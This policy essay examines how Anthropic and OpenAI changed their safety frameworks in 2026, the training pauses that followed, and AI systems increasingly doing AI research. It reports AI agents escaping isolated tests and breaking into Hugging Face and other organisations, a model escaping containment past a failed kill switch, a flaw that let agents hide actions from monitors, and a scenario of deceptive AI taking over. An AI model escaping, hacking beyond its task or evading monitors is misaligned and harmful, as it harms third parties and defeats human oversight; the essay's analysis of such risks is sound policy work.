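Because Anthropic acted as a precaution, it was also unclear which of its other promises applied. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked whether the company had technically broken its original promise about ASL-4, since it never said that Claude Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold. A promise that depends on a model reaching a threshold may never take effect if the company says only that it cannot rule out that the model has reached it.

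### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with version 3.0, which has no such general commitment.

One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. The company had expected a crossed threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act, but it found that it could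 not make a strong case to them while it was uncertain itself.

Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. For example, the top level of RAND's security scale for model weights is meant to stop the most important operations of the most capable intelligence services. RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

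The other reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

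Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for AI that could help expert teams develop new biological weapons worse than any past catastrophe. Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and to advise policymakers, but it recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably have to reach the fourth of RAND's five levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the other unilateral commitments, which mostly involve reporting on risks and pursuing published goals.

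Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies when a competitor has an equally capable model but can't make that argument, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

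The burden of proof has also moved. In 2025, uncertainty favoured caution because Anthropic had to add safeguards unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold. Under version 3.0, uncertainty favours continuing over delay. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack enough information about them.

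### The argument over the change

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, argued for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". But he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

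Critics replied that Anthropic had given people a different impression. One commenter on the same LessWrong post wrote that in almost every conversation he had on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and urged him to hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how far the company broke its promises, and whether it benefited from people who had relied on them.

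Anthropic may not have broken its written policy, which allowed for revision. But the company had described its promise to pause as the policy's most notable feature, and people who chose to work there or support it because of that promise had reason to feel misled.

Version 3.0 also acknowledges that the situation it warns about, in which one developer pauses while reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its general promise based on a forecast. It could have kept the promise and added an escape clause for that situation, as Karnofsky had suggested in 2024. The clause would have required Anthropic to produce evidence about a competitor before continuing.

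Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. A version in April stated explicitly that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The February wording covered AI that could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources and expert support. The new wording covers AI that can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide. Anthropic says this describes the threat better. The new threshold is also harder to meet, since a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing the specialists. When the Environment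 Agency revised its plan for the Thames, it changed its dates and estimates but did not lower the level of protection it had promised London. Anthropic has changed the protection it promises as well as its risk estimates and definitions of danger, all within the same policy.

### OpenAI: from High to Critical

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework sets a High level and a higher Critical level for several kinds of dangerous ability. The Critical level calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online, as High in biology in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in hacking in February 2026. It did so as a precaution in both cases, without definitive evidence that either model had reached that level.

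Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. An AI system is Critical if it can find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks with little human help. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) adds that such a system could devise an attack strategy from a broad objective. Somebody has to decide whether a model meets this description, because no test score settles it.

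OpenAI had already begun to tighten its controls while developing Astra. It ran the model in isolated environments, limited its access to networks and tools, encrypted the weights more strongly and added monitoring. But some of its work with Astra still did not meet the new requirements when the trigger came, and OpenAI paused that work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

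Many research projects involving Astra or hacking were still paused on 18 August, waiting to meet the stricter standard, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. OpenAI had also paused some of its training, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The new monitoring required about 20% more computation, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI made these sacrifices during a close race, before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

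After further tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. No earlier OpenAI model had met it. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

OpenAI could still release a model with a Critical rating if the safeguards were strong enough. It limited access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools and added automatic checks on the model's actions. If the checks flag an action, a ChatGPT user may have to review it, while a task running through another company's software stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the checks might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

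OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test Astra before the release, but the company itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Less than a month passed between the first warning and the release. That may have been enough for OpenAI, which had been working on the controls for longer, but it gave people outside the company very little time to examine the evidence and object.

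The Critical threshold also came too late to prevent one serious incident. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full hacking ability. Astra was not among them, and OpenAI had not rated any of them Critical. Models below the threshold can evidently do serious damage under those conditions, so a framework that reserves its strictest controls for Critical models needs a separate trigger for applying strict controls during such tests.

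### Less time between thresholds

AISI, the British testing institute, tracks models' hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete. It first estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded that trend.

Shorter doubling times bring thresholds closer together in time. If a second threshold corresponds to tasks eight times as long as the first, models need three doublings to get from the first to the second, which takes 24 months at the original rate and about 14 at the revised one.

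The buffer that Karnofsky recommends has to widen too. If the safeguards take L months and the task length doubles every D months, work has to begin when models can complete tasks that are

2^(−L/D)

as long as those at the threshold. Suppose that a threshold corresponds to tasks of 20 hours and that the safeguards take seven months, about as long as Anthropic spent between publishing its plan for ASL-3 and activating it. With a doubling time of 8 months, the developer has to start when models can do tasks of 10.9 hours. With 4.7 months it has to start at 7.1 hours, and with 3 months at 4 hours.

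If a developer started at 10.9 hours and planned on 8 months, but the true figure were 4.7 months, its models would reach the threshold about three months before its safeguards were ready. AISI revised its estimate by about this much, so a company that relied on the first figure could have made this mistake.

Regular reports also go out of date faster. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Over six months, models would progress to hacking tasks about 1.7 times as long at the original rate and 2.4 times as long at the revised rate.

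OpenAI's dates are consistent with this, though they are weak evidence for it. Six months after it first treated a model as High in hacking, OpenAI could not rule out Critical. But the February rating was a precaution, so that model may have been some way below High, and task length is only a rough guide to whether a model can break into a well-protected system. Still, if the safeguards for Critical take seven months to build, a company on the same timeline that starts building them when it first declares a model High will finish a month late.

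### Safeguards and pauses

The table compares what each company knew at each decision with what it did.

| Decision | Evidence | Was the threshold crossed? | Were safeguards ready? | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests related to chemical and biological weapons | Not ruled out | Yes | Carried out, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
| High in biology for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Tests of help with biological threats | Not shown | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement | Released with added safeguards |
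| High in hacking for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Tests of hacking ability | Not ruled out | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement | Released with added safeguards |
| Anthropic's levels above ASL-3, February 2026 | Ambiguous tests, harder to interpret with each model | Not according to Anthropic | No, and largely undefined | Rewritten |
| Warning about Astra, 7 August 2026 | A few days of internal tests, and expert opinion | Not ruled out | Only for some of the work | Other work paused |
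| Critical for Astra, 1 September 2026 | Further tests | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement | Released with limits |

A company concluded that a model had crossed a threshold in only one of these cases. Both companies added safeguards while they were still unsure, so precautionary rules mattered much more than proof. A commitment to add safeguards only after a demonstrated crossing would have had no effect until September 2026.

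The thresholds worked best as internal deadlines. Anthropic credits its policy with making staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and the early work on ASL-3 supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic's account of its own influence is naturally favourable, but the sequence of events is consistent with it.

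Companies can meet some safety goals without a threat to stop. Version 3.0 introduced a public list of safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. One was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. This is encouraging, but the goal never required Anthropic to delay a model, so meeting it is weak evidence of how the company would act if safety conflicted with a launch date.

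The commitments weakened where they would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic provided the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at what it called a reasonable cost. Then, before it reached the levels where it expected to need help, it withdrew its promise to pause. In November 2026 it determined that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy's plan for that point is security research, closer monitoring and further assessment, and that the company could not commit to the industry-wide measures by itself.

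Companies can sometimes delay unilaterally despite competition. OpenAI paused work on Astra without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive has cited his company's delay of its Mythos model as a decision that put safety first, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi. A company that pauses for a few weeks may lose only part of its lead, but one that pauses indefinitely could lose its place among the leading developers. Anthropic's argument is much stronger against promises of open-ended pauses. A commitment to a fixed delay, such as 60 days for outside testing whenever a company finds it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, might therefore last even though a promise to stop indefinitely did not.

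Anthropic and OpenAI now expect governments to help with longer slowdowns in AI development. To slow development, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls for the companies to act together and for governments to intervene.

Investors have become another source of pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. The founders had told investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of AI capabilities, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. But legal experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) warned that concern for the share price could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model.

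Anthropic's board must approve any change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. A trust set up to protect the company's mission can appoint four of the seven directors, but policy changes require only consultation with the trust, not its approval. The company's seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them.

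## The training pauses of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their capability thresholds before any model had reached them. Several of the 2026 pauses instead followed incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools) broke into other organisations' computers. An incident is harder to dispute than a test result, but it is useful as a trigger only if people notice it, decide what to do and act before the harm is permanent.

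### Nine days to find the cause

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of OpenAI agents' hacking ability, run on OpenAI systems that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to complete the test. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already ended the attack without OpenAI's help, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

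OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alarm went off because a second group of agents was attacking OpenAI's internal systems in a separate incident. While investigating, staff found login credentials for Hugging Face and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. Without the second incident, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

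There had also been earlier warnings, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took the server offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet by a new route the following day.

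On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, people had a warning and the power to stop the test, so a faster alarm would not have been enough. They needed a rule for when to use that power, such as stopping any test in which agents misuse internal systems. Such a rule would produce false alarms, but interrupting one test for a few days does little harm. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The restart on 7 July was a separate mistake, because OpenAI had repaired only the weaknesses it knew about, and a single unknown weakness was enough for the agents.

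Outside reviewers examined only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to look at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the earlier alarms or the week OpenAI took afterwards to identify its agents.

### Longer delays elsewhere

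In another AI incident, which involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access occurred on 18 June, but the government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. After an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic did not discover that Claude had broken into three organisations until staff reviewed 141,000 past test runs.

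These delays don't all measure the same thing. The 84 days in the Medicare case run until somebody told the government, so they do not show how quickly anyone noticed the access. But a government that wants to respond has to wait for both, and then needs time of its own. An incident can serve as a trigger for preventing permanent harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

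In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to identify its agents and another five to stop all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It took emergency measures sooner, but still too late to prevent a harm that became permanent within a week. In the Medicare case, officials could not have begun to respond for 12 weeks.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten each step. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the company's monitors detect worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the model.

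By November, OpenAI could stop a model within 35 seconds of deciding to, using a central system described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If that system fails, the company's frontier research models cannot run until it works again. This precaution was sensible because OpenAI's previous kill switch had failed during a model's escape in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

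If everything works, a dangerous model now runs for about an hour after the monitors notice it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents in July took almost 13 hours to gain administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers, so a one-hour response would probably have been fast enough. But the hour starts only when the monitors notice something. METR and Redwood reported in October that they had found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

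### What stopped and what restarted

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause had ended, but the company's largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a halt to external hacking tests and a pause of several weeks in riskier kinds of training.

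OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model escaped onto the internet. The company's incident report gives the escape as the reason, but KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents' unexpected behaviour towards government websites. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded several times, using previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI made repairs.

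OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

| What stopped | For how long | Condition for going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks in summer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
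| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs, better monitoring and no internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a successor released in November | OpenAI's safety criteria |
| Anthropic's training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | Satisfactory progress on security |

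In every case the company set its own condition for resuming and decided when that condition had been met. For the pauses that followed incidents, it also chose the condition after stopping. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a pause ended because the danger had fallen or because the delay had become too expensive. A condition published beforehand, as in an if-then commitment, would be easier to check.

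Anthropic's delay is closer to such a commitment. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. The company had decided to require better alignment and security before starting, and would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei still called a general stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

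Neither company had a general halt in force in early December. OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models two months earlier. Staff at both companies had told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable but harder to control, and that colleagues were discussing whether to keep future models inside the company or stop training more advanced ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises the interviews, notes that neither company had adopted such a policy for its whole next generation of models.

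Keeping a model inside the company would not be enough, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release.

### When one company stops

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a leading developer can interrupt training and hold back a finished model despite competition, at least for some weeks. OpenAI also moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, so it could study or use them again.

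The pauses are poor evidence that rivals would stop. In mid-August, with OpenAI's largest run on hold, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in the month that Anthropic had planned to begin its next round of pre-training. A few hours after Amodei announced the delay to that round, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people. Their proposal might lead to coordination later, but it was not a matching pause.

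No government ordered any of these pauses. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August over the model's hacking ability, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration. Officials who depend on such notices will get the least information from the companies that are most reluctant to stop.

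### Governance after a crisis

Governments might still use an incident to introduce stronger rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, examines three earlier crises to find out when this happens.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to act, and the G20 gave governments a place to coordinate. Under one of the lasting reforms that followed, regulators score how important each bank is to the world's financial system. Banks above a certain score automatically face closer supervision and must hold more capital.

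The second case was WannaCry, malicious software that in 2017 locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical reputation helped it coordinate the response. The government later centralised its handling of such attacks. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

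COVID-19 did far more damage but led to few lasting international institutions or procedures. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. They add that the opportunity passes as attention fades, so governments should draft agreements and define emergency powers in advance. Similarly, diplomats drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in cooling, years before countries agreed to it in 2016.

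Three cases cannot isolate the effect of preparation. The financial crisis also hurt every major economy at once and had causes that experts understood, which would have made cooperation easier whatever institutions were in place. The paper counts both among the conditions for success. Its finding is plausible, but the response to the incidents of 2026 is a useful further test.

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and, as NDTV Profit noted, not legally enforceable. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, already had the power to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about escapes. This supports the Chatham House finding.

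Missing institutions only partly explain the accord's weakness. A prepared institution makes a quick response possible, but someone with authority still has to choose to respond. The American government already had experts at CAISI who could test models, and the administration could have asked Congress to give them more power, but Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI.

The agreement between the United States and China looks more like the preparation that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. They propose emergency channels modelled on the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel and the dialogue could help prevent one country from mistaking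 an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but neither limits what anyone may train.

Officials can use the channel only for incidents they know about. If a company takes 84 days to tell its government, the other government will wait at least as long. A legal deadline for companies to report incidents would therefore make the channel much more useful.

### If the first serious incident is permanent

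The strongest reason not to wait for a crisis is that the first serious one may do irreversible damage. Suppose that governments will act only after three serious incidents, and that each has an independent 10% chance of doing permanent damage. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^3, or about 73%, so waiting carries about a 27% chance of permanent damage. Better institutions would improve how governments acted after the third incident, but would not repair damage from the first.

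The attack on Hugging Face was mostly recoverable. The companies replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt servers, and OpenAI improved its monitoring. Other incidents sometimes also start small and give warning of worse ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed, then used those failures to design new tests.

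But AI incidents, unlike rising water on the Thames, may not occur in order of severity. An agent might copy a model's weights to outside computers the first time it escapes, and pausing training would not bring them back. Safeguards against such harms have to be in place before the first incident, and a near miss has to trigger the response. The alarm of 27 June was a near miss, and responding to it would have meant stopping a single test.

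## Letting AI systems develop their successors

Letting AI systems develop their successors is the choice that people in the AI industry most often call critical, and it may happen without any incident to mark it. AI systems already help build new models by writing code, running experiments and checking results. If they took over the whole process, from deciding what to try to training the model, each generation of AI would develop the next without human help. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

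### The feedback loop

As AI systems do more of the research, better systems arrive sooner and can take over still more of it. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, notes that in some economic models this loop compresses many years of progress into months.

The loop may also weaken, because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose each generation of models makes research k times as fast, and each improvement takes h times as much work as the one before. Each generation then takes

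h / k

times as long to develop as the last. If the first takes 12 months, k is 1.5 and h is 1.2, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If h is 1.8, they take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months, although AI is still making research half as fast again each time. Nobody knows either number well, and both could change along the way.

Any part of the work that AI doesn't speed up also holds back the rest, which engineers know as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process goes

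1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With p at 80%, even instantaneous AI would make research only five times as fast. Anthropic has met this problem already. As its Claude models wrote more of the company's code, the people reviewing the code became the slowest part of the process, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

A company can remove the bottleneck of human review by letting AI do the reviewing as well. This would speed up development, but it would also remove the people most likely to notice that something had gone wrong. Companies will therefore often face the most commercial pressure to hand over work in the areas where human checks are most important.

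The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has sketched. Progress might stall because chips or energy run short, though the company thinks this is unlikely. AI might keep making research more efficient while people set its direction, so that 100 people could do the work of 10,000. Or AI might take over the research entirely. Anthropic believes it is now in a period of rapid gains under human direction.

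### Kaplan's decision and the branch in *AI 2027*

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told The Guardian in 2025 that humanity would have to decide by 2030, and perhaps as soon as 2027, whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves. Landymore, in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment*, quotes his main worry, that "once no one's involved in the process, you don't really know" what the systems are doing. Kaplan conceded that AI might already be as good as it will ever get, though he did not expect that. Landymore adds that warnings like this one also publicize the industry.

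*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, presents the choice as one decision by a small committee of company leaders and officials. AI agents automate coding and then AI research during 2027. That autumn, researchers find signs that the newest system is deceiving them, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one version they do, and AI systems eventually kill everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the other they go back to older systems that they understand better. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the scenario a "work of fiction", as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

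Hinge-point analysis would start from the loss of control and work backward. People can no longer correct an AI system once it can resist them. Before that, they may lose the ability to tell what it is doing, and even earlier they may stop checking because it takes too long. The most important decision is therefore who sets a successor's goals and who reviews the work on it. People have to make that decision while they still understand the research well enough to do both jobs.

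Handing research over to AI systems is reversible at first. A company can switch off its agents and put people back in charge, as long as the agents haven't copied themselves elsewhere and enough of its staff still know how to do the work. Reversal gets harder as AI systems produce methods that the staff can't follow, and it may become impossible if a system disposed to avoid correction helps design its successor.

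Companies could let AI systems develop their successors without ever formally deciding to, because they are handing over research one task at a time and each step looks much like the last. Few people are making these decisions, and even fewer AI systems might be involved. In an interview with Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours explored a future in which up to five companies each run a million copies of their few best models. In that future, about ten distinct AI minds would decide almost everything.

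### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It also covers how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, people do everything. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution with no person involved.

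In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

These figures are rough. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic worked them out from Slack messages and other internal records. Other companies have no standard method for producing comparable numbers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes the risk of having AI systems assess AI-generated work. A model that overrated its own contribution would push the index up.

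Sarma and colleagues proposed a trigger that is met when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic has met it depends on what "substantially automates" means. If it means that AI collaborates, Anthropic passed that point before September. If it means that AI leads, the company was about halfway there in August, and if it means that no person takes part, the company had not started.

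Two readings aren't enough to predict what will happen next. If the share that Claude leads keeps rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach half in February 2027. If it instead kept growing at the same percentage rate, it passed half by early October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's post on the METR findings, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

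OpenAI judges its progress by the kind of worker its systems could replace. On 6 September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that the company might "totally fail" to reach this target. OpenAI now says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

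Supervision of AI agents is already largely automatic. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An AI monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand. About 50 of those reach a person, which is roughly one in every one or two million records. Staff see far more of the agents' work than that in their own jobs, but the company relies on its monitors to select records for closer review.

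### Anthropic's research at twice the old pace

The share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to how much it speeds up progress, because AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and still save little time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company's model reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

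Anthropic's own view of this changed quickly. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In early November, Anthropic warned in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who read METR's findings later that week, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

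METR published its own findings on 5 November, after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

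METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

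Staff who used the company's best unreleased model gave much higher figures, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. But the answers conflict with a doubling less than they seem to, because by Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain on 55% of the research process, with no gain on the rest, would make the whole process twice as fast. The same law suggests that AI's help with work that people still direct must matter a great deal. If Claude instantly did the 26% of work that it leads but sped up nothing else, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (taking the index as a share of working time). METR's interviewees likewise said that AI mostly assists, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

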